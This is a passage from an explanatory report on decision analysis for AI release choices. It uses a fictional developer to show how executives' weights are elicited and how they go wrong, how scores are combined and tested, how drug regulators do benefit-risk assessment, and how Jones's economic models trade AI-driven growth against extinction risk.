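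Executives may find it easier to choose between packages than to produce numbers. An interviewer could ask, "Would you rather release with a 2.0% risk at no cost, or with a 1.2% risk for $600 million?" If they choose the second package, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth at least $750 million to them. If they then refuse the same reduction at $800 million, it is worth at most $1 billion per point. This method assumes that people choose consistently, and each answer gives only an upper or lower limit. A well-placed question halves the remaining range, so four questions can narrow a range of $1.6 billion to $100 million. Covering both money and lead, with a few repeats to catch inconsistent answers, might take half an hour.

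The last method is the standard gamble. The analyst asks what probability of the severe incident, with no loss otherwise, would be as bad as losing $600 million for certain. An executive who answers 1.2% values avoiding the incident at $600 million ÷ 0.012, or $50 billion. The answer reflects the executive's attitude to risk as well as how bad the incident would be. The method also assumes that people take probabilities at face value, which is hard when the probabilities are this small.

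The analyst can avoid tiny probabilities by using two gambles. Suppose an executive thinks that losing $600 million is as bad as a 12% chance of a smaller incident, and that the smaller incident is as bad as a 10% chance of the severe one. Multiplying the two probabilities again gives a 1.2% chance of the severe incident, although errors multiply as well. Finding each probability takes several attempts, so gambles are at least as slow as choices. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, concentrate on methods in which the analyst asks people directly how strongly they prefer one thing to another, and describe these methods as widely used.

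### Why "how important is safety?" gives a meaningless weight

Suppose an executive says that safety is three times as important as money, so the analyst gives risk three times the weight of cost. Across all four options, risk varies by 1.2 percentage points and cost by $600 million, so a one-point reduction in risk is worth 3 × $600 million ÷ 1.2, or $1.5 billion. Without option D, risk varies by only 1.1 points and cost by $250 million, and with the same weights a one-point reduction is worth $682 million. The executive meant neither figure, because they were asked to compare safety and money without being told how much of each.

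In an example from the British guidance, a family buying a car would rightly call safety very important, but safety should have almost no weight in their choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. Morton and Fasolo call direct questions about importance meaningless and refuse to answer them. They allow that the answers may measure something psychologically real, such as a general attitude, but not the weight the calculation needs.

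The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, is based on such questions. For every pair of criteria, the decision-maker says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The analyst then calculates the weights from all the ratings. The method is popular. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed 61 environmental and energy decisions, 20 of which used AHP.

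The main objection to AHP is that its comparisons usually leave out the ranges, which was also the problem with the executive's "three times as important". Repeating the comparisons lets an analyst catch contradictions, but people can give consistent answers even when the question has no definite meaning.

The scale also limits the weights. Marttunen and colleagues cite a calculation that no criterion can get more than 0.75 of the total weight if there are four criteria, or 0.50 if there are ten. In the fictional case, a ratio of 9 to 1 between risk and cost would cap the value of a percentage point at $4.5 billion. A developer that feared an incident with millions of deaths might want a far higher value. The weights also depend on which numbers stand for the verbal ratings.

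Morton and Fasolo describe research in which people who were less numerate and more verbally fluent found verbal scoring more manageable. With MACBETH, another method, they can use words without losing the ranges, because they judge whether the difference between two particular options is "weak", "strong" or "extreme".

### The fictional panel's weights

The three executives use swing weighting. They judge the fall in risk from 2.0% to 0.8% to be the most valuable improvement and rate it 100. They rate saving $600 million at 60 and keeping six months of lead at 40. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for risk, 0.3 for money and 0.2 for lead.

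To turn the weights into an exchange rate, the analyst divides each one by its range:

value of one point = (0.5 ÷ 1.2) ÷ (0.3 ÷ $600 million) = $833 million.

The same calculation with lead gives (0.5 ÷ 1.2) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 6), or 12.5 months, so a month of lead is worth about $67 million. If the executives are consistent, their answers under the other methods should agree with these figures. They should answer 12.5 months to the matching question and 0.72% to the gamble, and they should be willing to pay $600 million to go from 2.0% to 1.2%, but not $700 million. If an executive hears "12.5 months" and says that four would be the absolute limit, that answer contradicts the ratings, which would not have exposed the problem on their own.

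The executives' ratings also don't match the $50 billion of harm given in the case. If one percentage point is worth $833 million, avoiding an otherwise certain incident is worth a hundred times as much, or $83 billion. The executives must either explain the difference or revise their ratings.

They may think the $50 billion leaves out some of the harm to other people, such as deaths. In that case they should add it to the estimate, where others can question it. If they were thinking of lawsuits against their own company, those costs belong in a separate column. They may also believe that causing a dollar of harm is worse than losing a dollar of revenue. That view is defensible, but they would have to justify a ratio of about 1.67 to 1.

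Or they may have rated "safety" without looking closely at the ranges. If they accept $50 billion and count harm to others dollar for dollar, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in risk is worth $600 million, equal to the cost swing. Risk and cost should then both get 100. Lead should get 67 if they still value a month at $67 million.

Suppose that the executives stand by their original ratings, and the board then rules out option D. The ranges shrink, but by different proportions.

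| Criterion | Range with D | Weight | Range without D | Correct new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2.0% to 0.8% | 0.50 | 2.0% to 0.9% | 0.71 |
| Cost | $600 million to 0 | 0.30 | $250 million to 0 | 0.19 |
| Lead | 6 months to 0 | 0.20 | 2 months to 0 | 0.10 |

If the analyst leaves the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the value of a percentage point falls to (0.5 ÷ 1.1) ÷ (0.3 ÷ $250 million), or $379 million. That is less than half the earlier figure, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To keep the value at $833 million, the analyst multiplies each old weight by the fraction of its range that is left, which gives 0.458, 0.125 and 0.067. Dividing these by their sum gives the weights in the last column. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* describes the same problem in environmental decisions, where keeping the weights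 constant makes the ranking of the options depend on the scales the analyst chose for scoring them.

Some analysts would leave money out of the weights. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the Government Analysis Function, tells British officials to weight only the benefits and compare them with the costs at the end. The executives would then rate only risk and lead, and would still value a percentage point at 12.5 months. But they would eventually have to decide whether the safer option was worth the money, and they would be less likely to notice the $83 billion.

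### How the answers go wrong

Even good questions get distorted answers, because people usually add too little weight to a criterion when its range grows. In two experiments, Fischer found that direct importance ratings did not respond to the range, while swing and trade-off weights responded too little (*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, 1995). Von Nitzsch and Weber also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested (*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, 1993).

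So asking the fictional executives to rate the swings again after D drops out might not fully correct the weights. If they moved each weight only halfway to its new value, a percentage point would be worth about $556 million. It is safer to calculate the new weights from the old exchange rate and then ask the executives whether they still accept that rate.

Marttunen and colleagues describe the same problem in a real wind-farm project. One stakeholder gave a change in public acceptance from 4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale seven times as much weight as a €117 million difference in investment costs, which implies that the one-point change was worth about €800 million. That may have been a sincere preference, but the weighting method did not make the ranges explicit.

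People are also insensitive to the size of the benefit they are asked to value. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. One explanation is that people consult their feelings, which don't grow in proportion to the number of birds. The executives could make the same mistake with small probabilities, since 2% and 1% may both register as "a small chance of disaster". This extrapolates from the bird studies, but it is easy to test. The analyst can ask what a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% is worth and later, separately, what a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% is worth. The first answer should be five times the second. If the two are nearly equal, the executives are responding to the idea of more safety rather than the amount, and the analyst can't use their answers to value each percentage point.

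How the analyst describes a probability can also affect people's choices. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between gambles with real payments. When the researchers split one of the possible events into two, the share of people choosing the option that did better in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits added less. In the fictional case, the safer package might therefore get more support if the analyst presented the 2% risk as 1% from stolen data and 1% from damaged power grids.

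The same thing happens with criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described using three to six criteria in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. Suppose the fictional analyst splits the $600 million cost into lost sales, engineering and customer support, at $200 million each. Executives would rate each part at 20 if they were consistent. If they rated each at 25 instead, the value of a percentage point would fall from $833 million to $667 million.

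Warning people about the bias may not prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, worked with local residents and students on a real decision about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even when participants were told to avoid it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs suggest that this happens because people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them and then adjust too little.

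However, an experiment in Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen's *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing a criterion could either raise or lower its weight. Marttunen and colleagues found a partly opposite pattern in real cases, where most of the analysts had people weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its criteria. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, a criterion under the heading with the fewest criteria got more weight on average than one under the heading with the most. A developer that listed eight kinds of harm under "risk" and only lost revenue under "cost" could therefore give too little weight to each harm. The fictional executives have just three criteria, so they can avoid this by rating them all at once.

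"Months of lead" has another weakness, because it is a proxy for things like influence over the industry or time to do safety research. In an experiment on pollution control that Marttunen and colleagues cite, people gave too much weight to the level of emissions relative to the illness the emissions caused. The executives might likewise overvalue a month of lead unless someone makes them say what they would do with it.

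The direction of a question also affects the answer. Sun and colleagues had 336 people state trade-offs between rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. They calculated weights once from comparisons with each person's most important criterion and once from comparisons with the least important. The average weight of the most important criterion was 0.592 by the first method and 0.553 by the second. For the middle criterion it was 0.272 and 0.331. The exchange rate between those two criteria therefore differed by about 30%. One person's weight for the middle criterion differed by 0.66 between the methods.

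Sun and colleagues think that people start from the worst level of a criterion and adjust too little from it. They recommend asking both kinds of question and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. In their data, the combined weights lay between the weights from each kind of question alone, or matched one of them. That would happen whether or not the combined weights were closer to what people really wanted, which nobody could observe.

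Results differ on how much the choice of method matters. Fischer found that trade-off questions produced a higher weight for the most important criterion than swing weighting did, while another study that Marttunen and colleagues cite found no difference between the two. Many of these experiments used students and made-up decisions, so the size of the effects may not carry over to executives deciding whether to approve a release.

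Choices between packages depend on where people think they are starting from. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between two jobs, one with a short commute and little social contact, the other with a longer commute and more contact. Among people told to imagine that their current job had a very short commute but left them isolated, 70% chose the job with the short commute, compared with 33% of those who imagined a very sociable job with a long commute. People disliked losing what they already had more than they valued an equal gain.

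A developer may judge a delay against the launch date it has already planned. Executives will feel a two-month delay as a loss if they expected to launch tomorrow, but not if they already expected to launch in two months. The analyst should also ask the question in reverse: "Suppose the plan is to launch in six months with a 1% risk. How many months earlier would the launch have to be before you accepted 2%?" If the two answers differ a lot, the analyst should keep both as a range.

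### Whose weights count

Executives have the strongest practical claim to set the weights, since they make the decision, but their pay and shares give them a financial interest in a release. Staff have some of the same financial interests, though they may know better what a delay would involve. A board can judge the trade-off against the company's mission. The public has the strongest moral claim, because the $50 billion of harm would fall on people outside the company.

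The weights can depend heavily on who takes part. Across 124 sets of weights that covered both environmental and economic objectives, Marttunen and colleagues found an average weight of 0.38 for environmental objectives and 0.22 for economic ones. They note that many participants were especially concerned about environmental and social effects, and that few would have had to pay for the projects, but they could not tell whether the weights were biased. A panel of executives would be in the opposite position, because caution would set their company back and they would bear little of the harm, so they would probably give risk less weight than the public would.

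Weights from the public are also problematic, because most people have no basis for judging what a month of lead is worth and would not lose the $600 million themselves. It would make more sense to ask how many dollars of revenue they would have the company give up to avoid a dollar of harm to people like them, and to leave the value of lead to the board. Gregory, who has studied community decisions about environmental risk, argues that efforts to involve the public often fail because the organisers are reluctant to address difficult trade-offs. Asking the public only whether safety matters would repeat that mistake.

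The executives could reasonably state the weights they are prepared to act on, and the board could see them beside separate weights from staff and a sample of the public. The executives would then have to explain any large gap between their weights and the others. Everyone should give their ratings privately before the discussion, as the experts did with their probabilities, and before anyone sees the options' total scores. Otherwise an executive who wants to release can work out which weights would favour releasing.

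Averaging all the ratings would hide the disagreement. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and do not describe individual behaviour. Even so, 20 of the 61 cases that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed presented only the mean for all participants, and 12 showed each person's weights.

Under the British guidance, the group should look for consensus, record the reasons for any remaining disagreement, and later test whether that disagreement affects the result. Suppose the chief executive would pay $400 million to lower the risk by one percentage point and the head of the board would pay $2 billion. The average, $1.2 billion, represents neither person's view. But if lead is worth nothing, option C is best for any value between $333 million and $3.5 billion, so both should choose it for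 this release despite their disagreement. If one of them had said $200 million, that person should have preferred B, and the board would have known which disagreement it had to settle.

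## Combining the judgements and testing the result

The fictional developer now has probabilities from its experts and weights from its executives. Analysts usually combine them by scoring each option on every criterion, multiplying each score by the criterion's weight and adding up the results. Option C, release to vetted customers only, has the highest total. The analyst then has to find out which errors or disagreements would change that result.

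### Adding up the scores

In an additive model, the total value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *u* is the option's score on one criterion and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The worst figure in the table scores 0 and the best scores 100. The scores in between are linear, so B's 1.2% risk, two-thirds of the way from 2.0% to 0.8%, scores 66.7.

| Option | Risk (weight 0.5) | Cost (0.3) | Lead (0.2) | Total |
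|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Release now | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| B. Two months, more safeguards | 66.7 | 75 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| C. Vetted customers only | 91.7 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 80 |
| D. Hold for six months | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Like swing weighting, the formula assumes that the executives' preferences on one criterion don't depend on the level of another. If they would rather lose $150 million than two months of lead when the risk is 0.8%, but not when it is 2.0%, no set of weights can represent what they want.

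An executive could easily think that a lead is worth having only if nothing goes wrong, because a severe incident would destroy the company's influence anyway. This hardly matters at these probabilities, since even under A there is a 98% chance of no incident. It matters more for a developer short of cash. If losing $600 million would bankrupt the developer and make its lead worthless, it should merge cost and lead into one criterion, such as the chance of still being a leading developer in two years.

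The weight on risk is probably the least certain number in the calculation. If the analyst varies it and keeps the weights on cost and lead in the ratio of 3 to 2, A has the highest total when the risk weight is below about 0.26, C from there up to about 0.89, and D above that. B never comes first, because it beats A only above 0.30 and C only below 0.12.

### Break-even values

Few executives could say whether 0.26 is a reasonable weight for risk. A break-even value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good, puts the same question in terms they can judge. Choosing C over A costs $250 million and a month of lead, which the executives valued at about $67 million, so $317 million in all. It removes 1.1 percentage points of risk. The two options are equally good if the harm *H* from an incident satisfies

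0.011 × *H* = $317 million,

which gives about $29 billion. C is better than A if avoiding the incident is worth more than that. This is the same switching point as the weight of 0.26, expressed in dollars.

The next table adds up each option's expected harm, cost and lost lead, in millions of dollars. The lowest total is best.

| Option | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $10 billion | $50 billion, probabilities × 1.75 |
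|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 1,750 |
| B | 883 | 403 | 1,333 |
| C | 767 | 407 | 1,104 |
| D | 1,400 | 1,080 | 1,700 |

C is best if the developer counts the full $50 billion. The second column shows a company that expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and ignores the rest. For that company, A is clearly best. The choice between A and C therefore depends mainly on whose losses count, which no test of the model can settle.

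The third column uses the experts' mean estimate for A, 3.5%, instead of their median, and raises the other probabilities by the same factor of 1.75. The break-even harm then falls to about $16.5 billion. So a developer that counts the full harm should choose C whichever way it pools the estimates, and one that counts only $10 billion should still choose A. At $50 billion, A becomes the best choice only if its true probability is below about 1.15% and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. Two of the five experts gave estimates for A below that level.

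The value of lead matters less. If avoiding the incident is worth $50 billion, A beats C only when a month of lead is worth more than the $300 million worked out earlier. B can be best only if a month is worth less than $25 million, and then only for a limited range of harm. D beats C only if avoiding the incident is worth more than about $683 billion, because the last tenth of a percentage point of risk reduction requires $350 million and five months.

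The Government Analysis Function notes that when public money is involved, British officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to cut down a long list of options. They must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

Break-even values also show whether a sensitivity test has covered the right range. *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine*, a comparison of arthritis treatments, gave benefits 60% of the weight and found that the result changed once this fell below 40%. It took the 20-point margin as a sign that its weights were reasonable. The fictional result would pass the same test, since C leads for any weight on risk between 0.3 and 0.7. But the company that counts only $10 billion in effect gives risk a weight of about 0.11, which is outside that range. The analyst should ask whether anyone involved would choose a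 value beyond the switching point, even if that point is far from the value used in the analysis.

### Which further test is worth its delay

More testing can improve the decision only if some result would change it. The value of information is

(expected value of the best choice after seeing the result) − (expected value of the best choice now).

Suppose that each of the five experts is equally likely to be right about A, and that the probabilities for the other options scale in proportion. Without more information, the developer chooses C. If it learned which expert was right, it would switch to A at a probability of 0.5%, saving $179 million, or at 1%, saving $42 million. Otherwise it would stay with C. Each answer has a one-in-five chance, so knowing it is worth about $44 million on average. A month of delay costs $67 million in lost lead and perhaps another $75 million in lost sales,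 so even perfect knowledge of the probability would justify only about nine days of delay.

A real test is less informative than that. Suppose the developer hires attackers to try to break its safeguards, and the probability that the safeguards hold is 90% if the most optimistic expert is right, 80%, 50% and 20% for the next three experts in order, and 10% if the most worried expert is right. If the safeguards hold, the mean estimate for A falls from 3.5% to 1.6%. If they fail, it rises to 5.4%. Both figures are above 1.15%, so the developer chooses C either way, and the test has no value for this decision even though the developer would learn a lot from it.

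A test of the vetting would be more useful. Option C relies on an estimate that vetting cuts the chance of a capable criminal group getting access and trying an attack from 40% to 18%. If the true figure is above about 23%, option B is better. Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that the figure is 12% and a one-quarter chance that it is 36%, which still averages 18%. The developer could find out which is right by submitting fake applications. If the figure turned out to be 36%, the developer would switch to B and save $333 million. A one-quarter chance of that saving is worth $83 million, which is more than the $71 million cost of waiting half a month.

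The developer may not need to wait, because it can start with C, test while vetted customers use the model, and open access later if the results are good. But it should not use these sums to cancel evaluations, because they cover only the uncertainties that somebody wrote down. A test might also reveal a kind of harm that isn't in the table, and its results could improve the next model's safeguards.

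### Where addition fails

In an additive model, enough money can make up for any level of risk. At the executives' rate of $833 million per percentage point, $40 billion of extra revenue would justify raising the probability of a severe incident from 2% to 50%. The executives gave that rate for risks between 0.8% and 2.0%, and analysts shouldn't extend it to 50%. But the formula doesn't include that limit, so an analyst could exceed it without noticing. The people harmed also wouldn't receive the $40 billion.

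Averages also hide the worst cases. If one severe incident in a hundred did $5 trillion of harm and the rest averaged $50 billion, the overall average would be nearly $100 billion. Half of that average would come from an event with a probability of 1 in 5,000 under option A. If that rarest incident did more than about $63 trillion of harm, option D would be the best. An expert panel can hardly tell 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000, so the case for a six-month hold may depend on a number nobody can estimate. For human extinction, it isn't clear what a dollar figure would mean.

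Judging releases one at a time also hides their cumulative risk. If ten releases each have a 0.9% risk of a severe incident, the chance of at least one such incident is 8.6%. Executives might accept every one of those releases individually but refuse the series as a whole.

Errors in the inputs tend to be correlated. If the experts underestimated how many criminals would try, all four probabilities are too low. Raising A's probability to 3.5% while leaving C's at 0.9% would greatly exaggerate C's advantage. Probability and harm can also rise together. Suppose it is equally likely that attackers are weak, with a 1% chance of a $20 billion incident, or strong, with a 3% chance of an $80 billion one. Multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives an expected loss of $1 billion, but the correct figure is $1.3 billion. An analyst can avoid this error by simulating whole situations,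 each with its own probability and harm, and then averaging the losses.

### Rules that limit compensation

The simplest alternative is a veto, where the developer removes any option that fails a minimum standard and then adds up scores for the rest. The Government Analysis Function suggests this for cases where good performance on one criterion shouldn't make up for poor performance on another. With a limit of 1%, A and B drop out and C beats D. But a veto makes the decision very sensitive to estimates near the limit. If the probabilities are 1.75 times as high, C is at about 1.6% and D at 1.4%, so no option is left.

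Several people may each hold a veto. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) treats AI deployment this way, because failing one critical check is often enough to block a release. In its model, each stakeholder only accepts or rejects a proposal. The paper's algorithms either find a proposal that everyone accepts or prove that none exists among the current options. If none exists, the developer should stop looking for a compromise and design a safer option.

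Proposals in this model can be mixtures, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a more robust one. Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options. Each option is rejected by at least one stakeholder, but all three stakeholders accept a mixture of the options in shares of 25%, 60% and 15%. The proof assumes that stakeholders care only about the average result. A security team might object that an attacker who reaches the robust model can keep trying until a request goes to the powerful one.

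A lexical rule puts the criteria in strict order and uses the second only to break ties on the first. If risk comes first, the developer chooses D, even if D is only slightly safer than C. If "never release" were an option and carried no risk, the developer would always choose it. A developer could count small differences in risk as ties, but deciding which differences are small enough is also a judgement about trade-offs.

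Outranking methods compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the total weight, and not unacceptably worse on any other criterion. If "enough" means 60%, C outranks B, because it is better on risk and lead, which carry 70% of the weight. Every other pair splits 50–50, so the method doesn't choose between A, C and D. If the developer also treats a tenth of a percentage point as too small to matter, C outranks D as well, but the choice between A and C remains open. A narrow win on a criterion counts as much as a wide one. The Government Analysis Function also points out that outranking gives only an order of preference, which officials can't compare with a cost.

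Multiplicative forms keep the trade-offs but make very bad scores harder to offset. In the product model, the analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*V* = *u*₁^*w*₁ × *u*₂^*w*₂ × … × *u*ₙ^*w*ₙ

A zero on any criterion makes the total zero. In the fictional case, C gets 78.5, B gets 69.1, and both A and D get zero. But A's zero on risk only means it is the riskiest of the four options. If somebody added an option with a 3% risk, A's score on risk would no longer be zero, even though nothing about A had changed.

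The developer should therefore fix the zero points independently of the list. For example, it could set them at a 5% risk, a cost of $1 billion and 12 months of lost lead, and set the best scores at no risk and no losses. With the weights adjusted to these wider ranges, A scores 70, B 78, C 82 and D 69. C still scores highest, but the zero points are now value judgements that somebody has to defend.

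### Drug benefit-risk assessment

The closest established practice is the assessment of medicines, where regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects before allowing its sale. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, describe how the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have used additive models. Both agencies rely mainly on structured written assessments and also use numbers for difficult cases.

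The manufacturer of Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, wanted European approval for its use in preventing anal cancer. In the company's analysis, vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination scored 46, and changing the assumptions made little difference.

The FDA first used the method for ticagrelor, a drug that prevents heart attacks but can cause bleeding. Trial data supplied the scores on six criteria, including cardiovascular death, stroke and fatal bleeding, and a group of experts set the weights. The analysis supported using the drug to prevent first heart attacks in high-risk patients, and the FDA later approved that use. Chisholm and colleagues want more regulators to adopt the method. These two cases show that it can fit into a real approval process, but not that it changed the regulators' decisions.

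*Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) report by an international group of regulators, companies and academics, is more cautious and treats quantitative analysis as optional. It considers such analysis unnecessary when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks or the reverse, and most useful when the balance is close or very uncertain. It recommends that analysts write down their plan beforehand and include some kind of sensitivity analysis in every assessment. The final decision remains "a judgement call" based on all the evidence. By that standard, the fictional release is a good candidate for quantitative analysis, because the result depends on which harm the company counts.

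The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial can count heart attacks and bleeds in patients who did and didn't take the drug, while the fictional AI developer relies on five people's estimates. Patients who risk side effects may also benefit from the drug, whereas most of the harm from an AI incident would fall on people who gain little from the release. An outside regulator examined Gardasil's numbers, while the developer gives its numbers to its own executives.

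Drug assessment also provides a direct test of whether the rule for combining scores matters. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, applied four such rules to the same trial data on two antidepressants and a placebo. The criteria were response to treatment, nausea, insomnia and anxiety. On fluoxetine, 45 of 100 patients responded, compared with 37 of 101 on the placebo, but 22 of 102 had nausea, compared with 8 of 102 on the placebo.

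Besides the additive and product models, they tested a multi-linear model, which adds some products of scores to the ordinary sum, and the Scale Loss Score. The Scale Loss Score is the sum of (1/*u*)^*w* across the criteria, where *u* is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest total is best. A score near zero produces a very large loss. They drew 100,000 sets of plausible response and side-effect rates from the trial data and recommended a treatment if it came out ahead in more than 80% of them.

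| Rule | Fluoxetine beats placebo, benefit weighted most | Fluoxetine beats placebo, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 66.9% | 7.2% |
| Multi-linear | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Product | 80.4% | 37.0% |
| Scale Loss Score | 81.4% | 47.3% |

When benefit had most of the weight, fluoxetine passed the 80% bar under the product model and the Scale Loss Score, but not under the other two. With equal weights, the additive model strongly favoured the placebo, while the Scale Loss Score rated the two treatments almost equally. Menzies and colleagues attribute the difference to the placebo's low score for benefit. They had set zero at a response rate of 20%, so the placebo's 37% scored only 28 out of 100, and the product model and Scale Loss Score penalise low scores heavily. A lower zero point would have reduced that penalty. The recommendation therefore depended partly on the choice of scale, as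 A's total does in the fictional case.

The journal version, *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports larger differences in simulated trials. One treatment had a 50% chance of benefit and a 50% chance of harm, and the other had a 90% chance of benefit and a 70% chance of harm. The additive model recommended the second treatment in 92% of trials, the product model in 32% and the Scale Loss Score in 13%.

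Correlation between benefit and harm also affected the additive model more than the Scale Loss Score. A strong correlation shifted the chance of recommending a given treatment by at least 2.5 percentage points in 21% of 729 scenarios under the additive model, and in 11% under the Scale Loss Score.

Menzies and colleagues recommend the product model or the Scale Loss Score. They judge the rules by two principles: nobody should recommend a treatment with almost no benefit or extreme risk, and people should accept more extra risk for a given gain when the benefit is small than when it is already large. Saint-Hilary had helped develop the Scale Loss Score to satisfy those principles, so its success partly follows from its design. The study couldn't show which rule was better for patients.

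The two recommended rules also work poorly when every option is bad. In one simulation, both treatments had a 90% chance of harm, but one had a 90% chance of benefit and the other 80%. The additive model recommended the better treatment in 75% of trials, while the Scale Loss Score did so in only 23%. Menzies and colleagues reply that doctors should use neither treatment. An AI developer could likewise reject every option if holding the model back is safe. But if a stolen copy is already circulating, every option may carry a high risk, and the developer still needs a rule that can distinguish between them.

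## Published models of speed against catastrophic risk

The fictional developer priced an incident at $50 billion, but nobody knows what dollar figure to put on human extinction. Some economists and philosophers avoid the problem by treating extinction as a risk of death to each person alive, because people already trade that kind of risk against money and time. Their models calculate how much risk to accept, how long to wait and how much to spend. The simpler models assume that a single decision-maker controls AI development. Models of racing drop that assumption and give very different results.

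### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption (what people can buy and use) at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Society should keep going until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. If the AI adds 10% a year to consumption at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

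How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. With a high *γ*, people who are already comfortable gain little from more money but would still lose a lot by dying.

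Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". The middle column below shows his result reworked for 1.5%. Each cell gives the best length of time to run the AI and the total risk of extinction over that time.

| *γ* | 1% a year | 1.5% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years, 33% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 years, 4% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | Never start |
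| 3 | 2.4 years, 2% | 0.5 years, 0.7% | Never start |

In the top left cell, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is half a percentage point higher, the 40 years fall to less than seven, and if it is a full point higher, people don't use the AI at all. The five experts in the fictional case gave estimates from 0.5% to 10% for a much more clearly defined event, so a similar panel could not tell which column applies.

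In Jones's second model the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total welfare of everyone over time, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
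|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limit is only 7.1%, even for infinite wealth, because when *γ* is 2, a person's welfare on Jones's scale is 6 today and could never exceed 7, however rich that person became. If the alternative were no growth at all, it would be worth taking a risk of at most one-seventh, or 14%, to reach 7. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the limit is half as high.

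Longer lives raise the limit far more than wealth does, because in this model an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can raise or lower the limit. For infinite consumption at a *γ* of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many more future people would enjoy the longer lives.

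Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all these limits. He also leaves out the option of delaying while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include that option and growth from sources other than AI. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best length of pause, and that the corrected version did favour pausing in some cases.

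### How much to spend on a lower risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should go towards preventing extinction. The best share *s* satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of 0.01, the formula gives about 1.8% of national income.

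Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes that a 1% risk arrives in ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

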